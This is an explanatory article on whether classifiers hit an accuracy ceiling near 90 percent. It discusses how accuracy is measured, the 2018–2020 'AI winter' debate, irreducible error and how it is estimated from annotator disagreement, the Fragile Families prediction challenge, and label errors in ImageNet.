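# Has machine learning reached a plateau? Accuracy ceilings in classification and what causes them

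## The 90 percent claim and what it could mean

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of these programs are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as marking an email as spam or not spam. Around 2020, after most of a decade of fast improvement, many programmers, journalists and researchers suspected that machine learning had peaked. They said that classifiers reached about 90 percent accuracy without much trouble but were very difficult to improve beyond that.

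One of the plainest versions comes from an online discussion, in early 2020, of *The Economics of AI Today*, an essay by Juan Mateos-Garcia that The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published on 18 January of that year. A commenter wondered whether machine learning had reached its peak, and packed three assertions into a few lines:

1. Anyone can now build a classifier that is right about 90 percent of the time, and much higher accuracy is very hard to reach.
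2. The cause lies in how such systems work. They pull many signals out of an input and fit a statistical model that maps the signals to results, which does moderately well given enough data and then hits a limit.
3. That level is fine for placing advertisements or ranking search results. It is a poor fit for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer does serious harm.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone could agree that scores stall near 90 percent but blame the tests rather than the method. It is also possible to think that the method has no limit anywhere near 90 percent and still refuse to let a 2020 classifier read an X-ray. The mechanism that the commenter described doesn't by itself imply a particular ceiling. Mapping signals to results might stop improving at 70 percent on one task and at 99.9 percent on another, so the figure has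 to depend on something about the task, the data or the test. The claim about the cause needs its own argument, which the comment didn't give.

The economists cited in Mateos-Garcia's essay were more enthusiastic about much the same technology. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call AI systems "prediction machines" because they make predictions cheap and abundant. The essay's example is Amazon's recommendation engine, which uses data about a shopper and similar shoppers to predict what that shopper might want. A bad recommendation costs next to nothing, so a mediocre success rate can still be profitable. Mateos-Garcia thought that economic models paid too little attention to error, and had earlier sketched one that includes the risk of algorithmic error in each industry and the cost of managing it with human supervision. The essay also suggests that a "mediocre" system could be productive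 enough to displace workers but not productive enough to create demand for labour elsewhere.

### What an accuracy figure measures

To build a classifier, somebody first collects examples and gives each a label, which is the category recorded as its correct answer. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) gives the standard example of thousands of images labelled either "cat" or "no cat". The labelled examples make up the training set. The program contains adjustable numbers, often millions, that determine how it turns an image's pixels into a category. Training, which replaces hand-written rules about what a cat looks like, means running the examples through the program, comparing each output with its label, and adjusting the numbers slightly to bring the outputs closer to the labels.

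The same procedure works on text. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, from the LIDS laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), mentions programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, and others that check whether a chatbot has given financial advice when it shouldn't.

A high score on the training set proves little. A program with enough adjustable numbers can in effect memorise the examples, flukes included, and then do badly on anything new, a failure that goes by the name of overfitting. The builders therefore hold back a separate collection, the test set, which plays no part in training. If the test set has *n* items and the classifier's output matches the label on *c* of them, then

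accuracy = *c* / *n*, and error rate = 1 − *c* / *n*.

A classifier that matches the test's labels on 900 of 1,000 images has an accuracy of 90 percent and an error rate of 10 percent. A fixed test that many groups use to compare their systems is called a benchmark.

The formula counts agreement with the labels, some of which are wrong because people who label thousands of images make mistakes. The figure also means little until it is compared with what a trivial program would score. If 90 percent of the images contain no cat, a program that always outputs "no cat" is 90 percent accurate. A program that always gives the same answer would score 10 percent with ten equally common categories and 0.1 percent with a thousand.

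In *Would 99% accuracy in ML data labeling for text*, a question on the programmers' forum Hacker News, worldwidekatie asked why machine-learning researchers seemed content with 80 to 90 percent accuracy. The poster, a qualitative researcher moving into data labelling, would never have given a client data with labels less than 99 percent accurate. Someone replied that the answer depends on the number of categories, and recommended a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve). For a cat detector, the AUC is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen cat picture a higher cat score than a randomly chosen picture without a cat. Random scores earn an AUC of 0.5 however rare the cats are, and a program can't earn a high AUC by always answering "no cat".

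### Counting correct answers and counting errors

Accuracy has another defect, and it bears directly on the impression of a stall. Take a classifier that improves from 90 to 95 percent. On 1,000 items its errors fall from 100 to 50. Now take one that improves from 98 to 99 percent, where errors fall from 20 to 10. The first gain looks five times as large as the second, yet each system has got rid of half its mistakes. In general,

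share of errors removed = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (100 − old accuracy),

with both accuracies in percent. One extra point removes a tenth of the errors at 90 percent and half of them at 98.

Suppose, then, that researchers halve the error rate on some task every two years, without ever slowing down:

| Year | Errors per 1,000 items | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80% | – |
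| 2 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 95% | 5 |
| 6 | 25 | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 98.75% | 1.25 |

Accuracy cannot pass 100 percent, so any long run of improvement eventually looks like a plateau on a chart of accuracy. The curve flattens soon after 90 percent, even though the same results form a straight line when the error rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios.

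This doesn't refute the 90 percent claim. The steady halving is an assumption, and only measurements can show whether errors on a real task fall that way. The proportional drop in errors also isn't always a better measure than accuracy. A firm that makes a million decisions avoids 50,000 mistakes by going from 90 to 95 percent accuracy and only 10,000 by going from 98 to 99, though both steps halve its errors. If every mistake costs the same, the first improvement is worth five times as much, as the accuracy figures suggest. The commenter's complaint was also about difficulty, which neither measure captures. Testing that requires knowing how much data, computing and human effort went into each step.

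The 90 percent figure sometimes refers instead to a share of the work on a product. Willison (2024) published a developer's remark that generative AI, which produces text or images, gets a builder to 90 percent of a solution very fast, but that the last 10 percent is the hard part and the part that matters. This resembles the older complaint, but it can't be confirmed or refuted with a test set.

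### The talk of an AI winter

Many people agreed with the commenter. Wikipedia's *AI winter* defines an "AI winter" as a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research. The phrase plays on "nuclear winter" and dates from a public debate at a 1984 meeting of the American Association of Artificial Intelligence. *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 newsletter article, counts two such periods. The first lasted for much of the 1970s. A 1973 report by James Lighthill on the field's lack of progress led British agencies to cut their funding, and American officials ended a large programme on speech understanding. The second ran from the late 1980s to the early 1990s, when cheap personal computers destroyed the market for the expensive machines that ran most AI software.

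By 2017 people were asking whether a third was on its way, though for different reasons. Some doubted the method. MIT Technology Review (2017) argued that nearly every recent advance depended on a three-decade-old breakthrough in deep learning, the training of neural networks (programs built from layers of simple connected units) with many layers. In a New York Times report that the Las Vegas Sun carried in June 2018, experts warned that AI could hit a "technical wall" and then face a popular backlash. The Berkeley professor Michael I. Jordan said in the report that trusting "these brute force algorithms too much is a faith misplaced". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, argued that high-stakes fields such as health might need other techniques.

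The doubters' best evidence was that products were late. In 2015, Elon Musk said a fully autonomous Tesla would be on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. By late summer 2018, Popular Science already said those dates looked misguided.

At a conference in July 2019, Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing they could afford for one experiment, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019). Pesenti cited an analysis by the AI company OpenAI, which found that the computing behind the most advanced systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012. At that pace, and at constant prices, a million-dollar experiment would be followed three years later by one costing a billion dollars. In Pesenti's account, more computing still brought gains and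 would keep doing so at a slower rate, but better software would have to make up the difference. As an example of more efficient software, VentureBeat cites Pluribus, a program that could take on world-class poker players after about $150 worth of training on rented computers.

Measurements of a stall were rarer than warnings of one. Slashdot's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* summarises a May 2020 report in *Science*. Researchers had compared a decade of competing techniques in a single subfield and found no clear evidence that the newer ones did better. A 2019 review of search engine algorithms put their peak in 2009. These findings are stronger evidence than a missed launch date, but they don't quite support the commenter's view that everyone could see the scores stall. Papers in these subfields had kept reporting improvement, and the stall became apparent only when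 somebody ran a fair comparison. The MIT computer scientist John Guttag suspected that the uneven comparisons were part of the cause, since people struggle to improve what they can't measure.

The pessimism lasted into the summer. Wladawsky-Berger (2020) quotes *The Economist*, which wrote in June that the technology was "running up against limits of one kind or another". Salem Press, a reference publisher, reports that some prominent researchers believed a new AI winter had begun.

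Meanwhile, investment and participation in AI were still growing. Venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70 percent more than the year before. *AI Winter Sets In* lists that rush of money as a danger, because hype was driving it and funders could lose patience, but sees little sign of a winter. It argues that AI was earning significant revenue, that research relied less than ever on government and institutional funding, and that the field's technical leaders knew deep learning's shortcomings and were working on them. Verdict reported record AI investment in Britain for 2019. Slashdot's *AI R&D is Booming, But General Intelligence is Still Out of Reach* reports that NeurIPS, the field's biggest conference, expected 13,500 people that year, 800 percent more than in 2012. This growth doesn't rule out a stall in accuracy, because a field can attract money for years after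 its results stop improving.

In AIhub's *Can we avoid another "AI winter"?* (2020), a conversation among seven researchers that March, Oskar von Stryk distinguished three meanings of "winter": overheated expectations cool down, funding falls, or progress stops. Steve Hanson thought the term usually referred to funding, and would have treated a drop in government money as the serious symptom. Michael Littman had grown less worried about a winter because so much AI was already in large-scale use. Sabine Hauert, another of the seven, conceded that they were probably a biased crowd. Tom Dietterich passed on an industry colleague's explanation of why success in one area might not be repeated in the next. When Google applied deep learning to speech recognition, its engineers had 20 years of experience with speech signals and could add the new component to software that already worked. A company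 that turns to self-driving cars has neither, and its managers may lose patience before the project succeeds.

### Six ways for a score to stall

A score can stop rising for at least six reasons, and each implies a different remedy.

| What holds the score down | What would get it moving again |
|---|---|
| The input lacks the information that settles the answer, so even the best possible classifier has to guess on some items. | A richer input, such as a sharper image or a second sensor |
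| Some of the test's labels are wrong, and correct outputs count as errors. | Correct labels, with no change to the classifier |
| The test is exhausted: it no longer separates good systems from better ones. | A harder or larger test, which may reveal progress that the old one missed |
| Each further gain costs more data and computing than the last. | Bigger budgets, cheaper chips or more economical software |
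| The method has reached its limit, because the task needs something that mapping signals to results can't supply. | A new idea; more data and computing of the same kind would be wasted |
| Investors and governments have pulled out, and fewer people are trying. | The return of the money, even without a new idea |

The commenter immediately concluded that the method had a limit. Pesenti was worried about rising cost, a concern much older than deep learning. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) recall in *The Great AI Reckoning* that Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks in the 1950s, admitted in an inaugural paper that more connections would soon overburden an ordinary computer. A withdrawal of investment is the hardest of the six to reconcile with the figures for 2018 and 2019, although many people feared that one was coming.

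Several causes can also limit the same score at once. For example, a classifier stuck at 90 percent makes 100 errors on a test of 1,000 items. Of these, 30 might be correct outputs counted as errors because the labels are wrong, 40 might be on images too blurred for any classifier to get right, and 30 might be mistakes that a better method would avoid. A perfect method would then raise accuracy to at most 93 percent. Correcting the labels would add three points, and the last four would require a better camera. The score would be just as flat with a different split, so finding the split requires other evidence, such as a check of the labels or a test of how well people classify the same blurred images.

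## When the input does not determine the answer

In the example of a classifier stuck at 90 percent, 40 of the 100 errors were on images too blurred for any classifier to get right reliably. A classifier can still guess, and some guesses will be correct. Suppose many photos came out as the same blurred image, pixel for pixel, and 70 percent of them were taken of a cat. The best possible answer is "cat", and it will be wrong 30 percent of the time. More training can't help, because the photos with a cat and the photos without one are identical.

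The irreducible error, or Bayes error, is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the given inputs. To calculate it, find the probability of the likeliest class for each input, average those probabilities over all inputs (common inputs count for more), and subtract the result from one:

irreducible error = 1 − average over inputs *x* of max P(class | *x*).

Suppose a spam filter sees only one fact about each email, which is whether it contains the word "invoice". Out of every 1,000 emails:

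| | Spam | Not spam | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "invoice" | 140 | 60 | Spam | 60 |
| Doesn't contain it | 80 | 720 | Not spam | 80 |

The most likely class has a probability of 0.7 in the first row and 0.9 in the second. The first row covers a fifth of the emails, so the highest possible accuracy is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.86, and the irreducible error is 14 percent. A million more emails would make the estimates of these proportions more precise but would not change the irreducible error. Adding the sender's address to the input would create new rows and might greatly reduce that error.

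### Two overlapping bell curves

Most inputs are richer than a yes or a no. Imagine a machine that sorts two equally common species of fish by length. Within each species the lengths follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), with the same spread for both. The two averages lie a distance *d* apart, in units of one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The best rule puts a cut-off halfway between the averages. A fish of the shorter species then fools the machine only if it exceeds its own species' average by more than *d*/2. The cumulative normal distribution, written Φ, gives the probability that a value lies less than a given number of standard deviations above its average. So the machine gets the shorter species right with probability Φ(*d*/2), and by symmetry the longer one too:

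highest possible accuracy = Φ(*d*/2).

At *d* = 2.56 this comes to 90 percent. If a team tried every known method on these fish, all the good ones would level off at that accuracy, and the team could easily conclude that machine learning had reached a plateau.

Suppose the machine also measures the brightness of the scales, that brightness separates the species as well as length does, and that the two vary independently within each species. Adding the two measurements doubles the gap between the averages, but the spread grows only by a factor of √2, because an unusually long fish is often not unusually bright. The effective distance is therefore √2 × *d*, and the limit at *d* = 2.56 rises to about 96.5 percent, reducing errors per 1,000 fish from 100 to 35.

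| Distance *d* | Limit with one measurement | Limit with two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 2.56 | 90.0% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 99.8% |

A second measurement helps more when it is independent of the first. Measuring length again with another ruler would add almost nothing, because the confusion comes from fish that really are long for their species, and they would measure the same again.

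The ceiling in this example comes from the inputs, not from machine learning. In *Classification at the accuracy limit*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022) checked on artificial data that very different programs reach the same ceiling. They used a small neural network and two classifiers built on probability theory: naive Bayes, which treats each measurement separately, and one that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and accounts for correlations between measurements. On two clusters of points one unit apart, all three reached an accuracy of about 0.69 (first row of the table).

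They then distorted the inputs. Replacing every number with its sign, +1 or −1, discards nearly all the information about a point's position, yet all three classifiers still scored 0.69. The cut-off between these clusters is at zero, so the best rule uses only the sign. Replacing every number with its cosine reduced accuracy to 0.5, the same as a coin toss, because a number and its negative have the same cosine, which made the two clusters coincide. Processing an input can destroy information about the class but can't create any. The many layers of a deep network therefore don't raise the limit, but they do rearrange the data so that a simple final step can get close to it.

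Metzner and colleagues then tested the classifiers on real recordings of brain activity from 68 sleepers. The task was to assign each 30-second stretch to one of five sleep stages. The neural network and naive Bayes both scored roughly 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the sleeper. The third classifier did badly, probably because these data don't follow bell curves. The researchers inferred that the first two had reached the theoretical limit because their scores agreed.

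That inference is much weaker than the result on artificial data, where they could compute the limit. They had reduced the 7,680 readings in each stretch to six numbers, and by their own argument such a step can lower the ceiling. Each classifier also learned from a single person's night, so both may have had too few examples. Two classifiers may agree because they have reached the limit of the data or because they share a handicap.

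### Estimating the limit from disagreement

For real photographs, nobody knows the probabilities in the formula, but the irreducible error can't be higher than an existing classifier's error rate on a fair test. A classifier with an error rate below a proposed limit therefore refutes that limit, but no classifier can establish one, because a later classifier may do better.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, proposed a direct way to estimate the irreducible error in tasks with two classes. If an input belongs to the first class with probability *p*, the best classifier errs on it with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. The irreducible error is the average of this error probability over all inputs. To approximate *p*, they ask many people to label the same item and take the share who choose the first class,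 called a soft label.

Suppose 50 annotators look at each of four pictures, and 50, 48, 30 and 5 of them answer "animal". The shares answering "animal", called soft labels, are 1, 0.96, 0.6 and 0.1. The shares giving the less common answer are 0, 0.04, 0.4 and 0.1, and their average, 0.135, is the estimated irreducible error. The calculation uses neither a classifier nor the pictures themselves. A hospital could therefore estimate the accuracy limit for a diagnosis from its doctors' stated confidence, without releasing patient records.

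With exact soft labels the method is unbiased, and Ishida and colleagues' formula for its precision implies that an estimate from 10,000 items will be within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95 percent of the time. But real soft labels aren't exact, and having too few annotators makes a task look less ambiguous than it is. If a picture is truly a toss-up, its contribution should be 0.5. Three annotators will agree by chance a quarter of the time, which makes the smaller share of the votes 0, and will otherwise split two to one, which makes it a third. The average contribution is then 0.25, half of what it should be. With 50 annotators it is about 0.44.

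Ishida and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which another group had collected about 50 annotators' answers for each test image. They merged the ten categories into two in four different ways, for example animals against artefacts, and compared the estimated minimum error rate for each with the error rates of four neural networks. The newest network, the Vision Transformer, had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum in all four cases.

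The network's error rate cannot be below the limit if both numbers are right. The researchers first suspected that the network had effectively trained on some of the test images, because CIFAR-10's test set includes duplicates of training images. They tested it on a version without the duplicates and then on an entirely new set of images. Its error rate rose, especially on the new set, but stayed below the estimated limit.

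The better explanation was how the images were labeled. CIFAR-10's creators searched for images using words such as "cat", shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and then had people remove the wrong ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten categories, which is harder, so they disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn at random from those annotators' answers, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimated limit. They concluded that the network had reached, or was about to reach, the irreducible error for CIFAR-10H.

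The conclusion applies to the unusual task of predicting what a randomly chosen annotator will say about a thumbnail. If 80 percent of annotators call a picture an animal, a network that correctly answers "animal" still counts as wrong one time in five. Against the original labels, the same network got only 0.05 percent of the images wrong on the animals-and-artefacts task. The pixels evidently determine the answer far more often than the annotators' disagreement implied. Human disagreement measures how ambiguous a picture is to people, and a program may pick up details that people miss. The method can also miss ambiguity, because it records none when all 50 annotators make the same mistake.

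Ishida and colleagues also collected their own annotations for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They estimated that the lowest possible error rate was 3.478 percent. An ordinary network, scored against the annotators' answers, had an error rate of 3.852 percent. If the estimate is right, about nine tenths of that network's errors were unavoidable.

Their other example gives a ceiling close to the 90 percent in the complaint. They treated the decisions of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, as a classification of papers into "accept" and "reject", and converted the reviewers' scores into probabilities. The estimated irreducible error ranged from 6.8 percent for 2017 to 9.6 percent for 2022, so the highest possible accuracy was between about 90 and 93 percent. This assumes that the final decision works like a coin toss weighted by the reviewers' scores. A program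 that also received the discussion that followed the reviews might do better.

Some of the method's flaws have remedies. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that having a limited number of annotators can only lower the estimate, and they tightened the bound on how far. For the two-class version of CIFAR-10, the earlier formula allowed a bias of up to 55.7 percentage points, which made it useless as a guarantee, while the new one allows at most 0.276 points.

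They also used calibration to correct soft labels that are systematically off, as with the shrunken pictures. Calibration adjusts the stated probabilities to match real frequencies, so that about 80 percent of items marked 0.8 belong to the first class. For this, they recommend sorting the items by soft label, then fitting the never-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best matches one trusted label per item. This method works if the annotators' answers put the items in the right order, even when the probabilities are wrong. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the inflated estimate to a plausible level.

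Even perfectly calibrated soft labels can give a wrong estimate of the irreducible error. Suppose a classifier could separate two equally common classes perfectly, but every item has a soft label of 0.5. These labels are perfectly calibrated, since half of the items belong to each class, but the estimated irreducible error would be 50 percent when the true value is zero.

### One classifier, two opposite verdicts

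Few datasets have fifty annotators per item. In GoEmotions, a more typical dataset, an average of 3.4 annotators labelled each text with emotions from a list of 27 or as neutral. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tested how much an estimated limit depends on the estimation method with so few annotators.

The highest accuracy a classifier can reach depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 60 percent of people read a message as angry and 40 percent read it as sad. If the correct answer is whatever one randomly chosen annotator says, even the best possible classifier, which always answers "angry", is wrong 40 percent of the time. If the correct answer is the majority view of a large crowd, "angry" is always right and there is no irreducible error. Inoshita's main results are scored against a randomly chosen annotator, which is partly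 why the error rates are so high.

With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a widely available classifier had an error rate of 38.8 percent. Treating the share of annotators who chose each class as its true probability gave an irreducible error of 25.8 percent, so the classifier could still have eliminated a third of its errors. A method designed for small samples, which allows for answers that three or four annotators happened not to give, estimated the irreducible error at 39.1 percent, which would leave the classifier no room to improve.

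An annotator who clicks the wrong button also creates disagreement, which looks like true ambiguity even when the text is clear. Inoshita fitted a model in which each annotator has their own rate of giving meaningless answers, then removed the estimated slips. This lowered the limit from 25.8 percent, with the labels taken at face value, to 19.7 percent.

Irony looked more ambiguous than offensiveness until the same correction brought the lowest estimates of irreducible error to 13.9 percent for irony and 13.7 percent for offensiveness. Much of the apparent difference had come from carelessness or confusion among the annotators. But the correction isn't fully reliable, because with so few answers per text the model can't cleanly separate annotators' mistakes from the effects of a small sample.

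Inoshita also split each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the limit and the other to score the classifier, because using the same people's answers for both would be circular. The irreducible share of the classifier's errors then ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the estimator and the treatment of slips. A share above 100 percent is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign that the estimate is wrong, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The share also varied with the classifier, from 73 to 101 percent across five classifiers with a single estimator.

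The only claim that held under every combination of settings is that at least about 33 percent of the classifier's errors on GoEmotions are irreducible. Better methods therefore could not bring the error rate to zero, but the classifier could be at its ceiling or still far below it. A single estimate cannot establish that emotion recognition is "saturated", because that conclusion depends on the choice of estimator.

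### Predicting what happens to people

When a classifier labels a photograph or a message, the answer already exists. Predicting people's lives is harder, because part of the answer may depend on things that haven't happened yet. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest test of such predictions, the Fragile Families Challenge.

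The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, tested the children, and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the study had produced 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. The organisers had also collected data at age 15 but had not yet released them, so they could run a fair contest. They picked six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), material hardship in the household, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. Contestants received the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for others. In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them built with machine learning.

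Three of the outcomes are quantities and three are yes-or-no events, so the organisers used a measure that covers both:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everybody).

*R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because *R*² uses squared errors, it makes the reduction in typical error look larger than it is. At an *R*² of 0.2, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is only about 11 percent smaller than from predicting the average for every child, and at 0.05 it is less than 3 percent smaller.

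The organisers' baseline was an ordinary regression on four variables that an expert had chosen. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. Entrants could use thousands of variables, but the best of the 160 entries were only slightly better than this baseline, and many were worse.

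The teams' predictions were also so similar that, for every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Averaging entries did not substantially improve accuracy. The teams all missed the same families, typically those with unusual results, such as a child with very high grades or a household that was evicted. This is the same argument as in the sleep-stage example, but stronger because it rests on 160 teams instead of two classifiers. A poor choice of method is therefore unlikely to explain the errors. But every team used the same families and the same variables, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the variables lacked the information or there were too few families to learn from.

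When Princeton's school of public affairs announced the results (Princeton SPIA, 2020), Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. She said it was too early to tell which.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), a team that included some of the same researchers, interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They concentrated on children whose grades had been much better or worse than the winning program predicted. They divide the error into two parts. Irreducible error is, here, the variation in outcomes among children whose recorded histories are identical. Learning error is the gap between a program's prediction and the true average for those children. The average squared error is exactly the sum of the two.

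The interviews turned up three sources of irreducible error:

- Some events came too late for the data. One girl's father died unexpectedly after the age-nine survey, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy at an online school spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered once his mother had moved him back upstairs.
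- Other influences were there to record, but no survey asked about them. An elderly neighbour had got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. The girl's average was 3.75, and the program had predicted 3.04.
- Some questions were too coarse. A girl who fought physically with her mother could say only that they were "not very close", the lowest option on the form. Her average was 1.25, and the prediction was 2.71.

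These stories are plausible, but they explain results after the fact, and almost any childhood contains an event that could account for good or bad grades. To guard against this, the team had each interview led by someone who knew neither the child's grades nor the prediction. This keeps the questions neutral, but it doesn't prove that the neighbour or the basement made the difference. It may be more informative that the interviews produced no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

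Learning error was probably large as well. The contestants had nearly 13,000 variables but only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. Even if an expert had cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a program would have had to estimate 500,500 effects from those 2,121 children. The best score for grades, 0.19, is therefore a lower bound on how predictable they are from these data. The true ceiling may be higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

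Richer data don't automatically lead to better predictions. Adding more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the program would have more to estimate from the same number of children. Government and company records cover far more people than any survey, but Lundberg and colleagues warn that the information in them may be less useful for prediction, and they consider the net effect an open question. They expect better predictions over very short periods, or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value.

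## Wrong and disputed labels in the test

Top scores on ImageNet, the most famous test of image classification, have stayed close to 91 percent for years, partly because some of the test's labels are wrong.

An ImageNet classifier assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to kitchen equipment. The standard test uses the 50,000 photographs in the "validation set", each with a single label. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs where the classifier's first choice matches the label.

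| Year | Classifier | Top-1 accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| 2016 | ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| 2018 | NASNet-A Large | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| Early 2020 | FixEfficientNet-L2 | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| 2023 | OmniVec | 92.4% | 7.6% |

The figures up to 2018 come from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), and those for 2019 to 2022 come from *image classification on imagenet*, OpenCodePapers' table of published results. Srivastava and Sharma (2023) reported the last figure in *OmniVec*. The figures aren't perfectly comparable because research groups differ in details such as whether the classifier is given one crop of each photograph or several (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021).

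The error rate fell by almost three quarters between 2012 and early 2020, and by about another fifth up to 2022. Then progress nearly stopped, with accuracy around 90 percent. OpenCodePapers still ranked CoCa first in January 2026. Its table leaves out OmniVec's higher score, but OmniVec's successor reached only 89.3 percent, according to *OmniVec2* (2025). The best of the ten classifiers that Volkov, Kisel and colleagues tested for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) scored 91.3 percent on nearly the whole test set.

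### The label ceiling

If 60 of a test's 1,000 labels are wrong, a perfect classifier, which always gives the true category, will score 94 percent because its answers won't match those 60 labels. This is the label ceiling, the score a perfect classifier would get on a test with some wrong labels.

Now take a real classifier that scores 90 percent on the same test. If it never happens to give the same wrong answer as the label, all of its 900 matches are among the 940 correctly labelled items, and its accuracy on those is 900/940, or 95.7 percent. Only 40 of its 100 apparent errors are certainly its own. More generally,

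score = (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *m*,

where *w* is the share of wrong labels, *a* is the accuracy on correctly labelled items, and *m* is the share of wrong labels that the classifier reproduces. With *w* at 6 percent, a score of 90 percent could mean any of the following:

| Wrong labels reproduced (*m*) | Accuracy on correctly labelled items (*a*) |
|---|---|
| None | 95.7% |
| Half | 92.6% |
| All | 89.4% |

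So to work out how good a classifier is, we need to know both the share of wrong labels and how often the classifier makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

Wrong labels can combine with blurred or ambiguous inputs. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) use a formula for this in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*. If the irreducible error is *R*, and a share *ρ* of the labels is replaced by random draws from *C* categories, the lowest reachable error becomes

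*R* + *ρ* × (1 − 1/*C* − *R*).

With 1,000 categories, an irreducible error of 5 percent and 6 percent random labels, the formula gives a minimum expected error of 10.7 percent, so no classifier's expected accuracy could exceed 89.3 percent. The formula assumes that the bad labels are random, but most real ones aren't.

Agreement between annotators can understate the highest score a model could reach. *The Hidden Bottleneck in AI*, an essay on object detection, scored one annotator's work against another's on a dataset called LVIS, got about 68 out of 100 on the field's usual measure, and concluded that no model could be expected to do much better. That ceiling is probably too low. If two annotators each label 90 percent of items correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on little more than 81 percent of the items, but a perfect classifier would match either of them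 on 90 percent.

### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of each category and then asked people whether the pictures showed it. Beyer and colleagues explain that a proposed label can look plausible until someone sees the alternatives. One picture labelled "quill" shows a feather boa. Many pictures also contain objects from several categories, and the single label usually depends on which search found the picture. A few categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically duplicates.

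The labels are inconsistent even for identical photographs. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found 797 test photographs that also appear in the training set, identical in every pixel, each with a different label there.

Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the test. They had 19 classifiers propose categories for each photograph, then narrowed the 19 to six whose proposals still included 97 percent of the labels that experts had accepted on a sample. If all the classifiers agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. Five paid online workers judged the proposals for each of the remaining 24,889 photographs. In the final set, if a photograph has more than one right label, any of them counts as correct. The researchers dropped 3,163 photographs that were left with no label.

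They then scored the original labels against the new set, as if a classifier had produced them. The original labels were right 90.0 percent of the time, slightly less often than the two best classifiers of early 2020, which scored just over 90.5 percent. The procedure could miss wrong labels, though, because nobody rechecked a label that every classifier had repeated.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used tests. They flagged items for which a classifier gave the recorded label a much lower probability than some other category. Five workers then reviewed each flagged item, and the recorded label was counted as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it. On average, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15 percent for a set of handwritten digits to about 10 percent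 for a collection of doodles. The figure for ImageNet was 5.8 percent, rounded to 6 percent in the arithmetic above.

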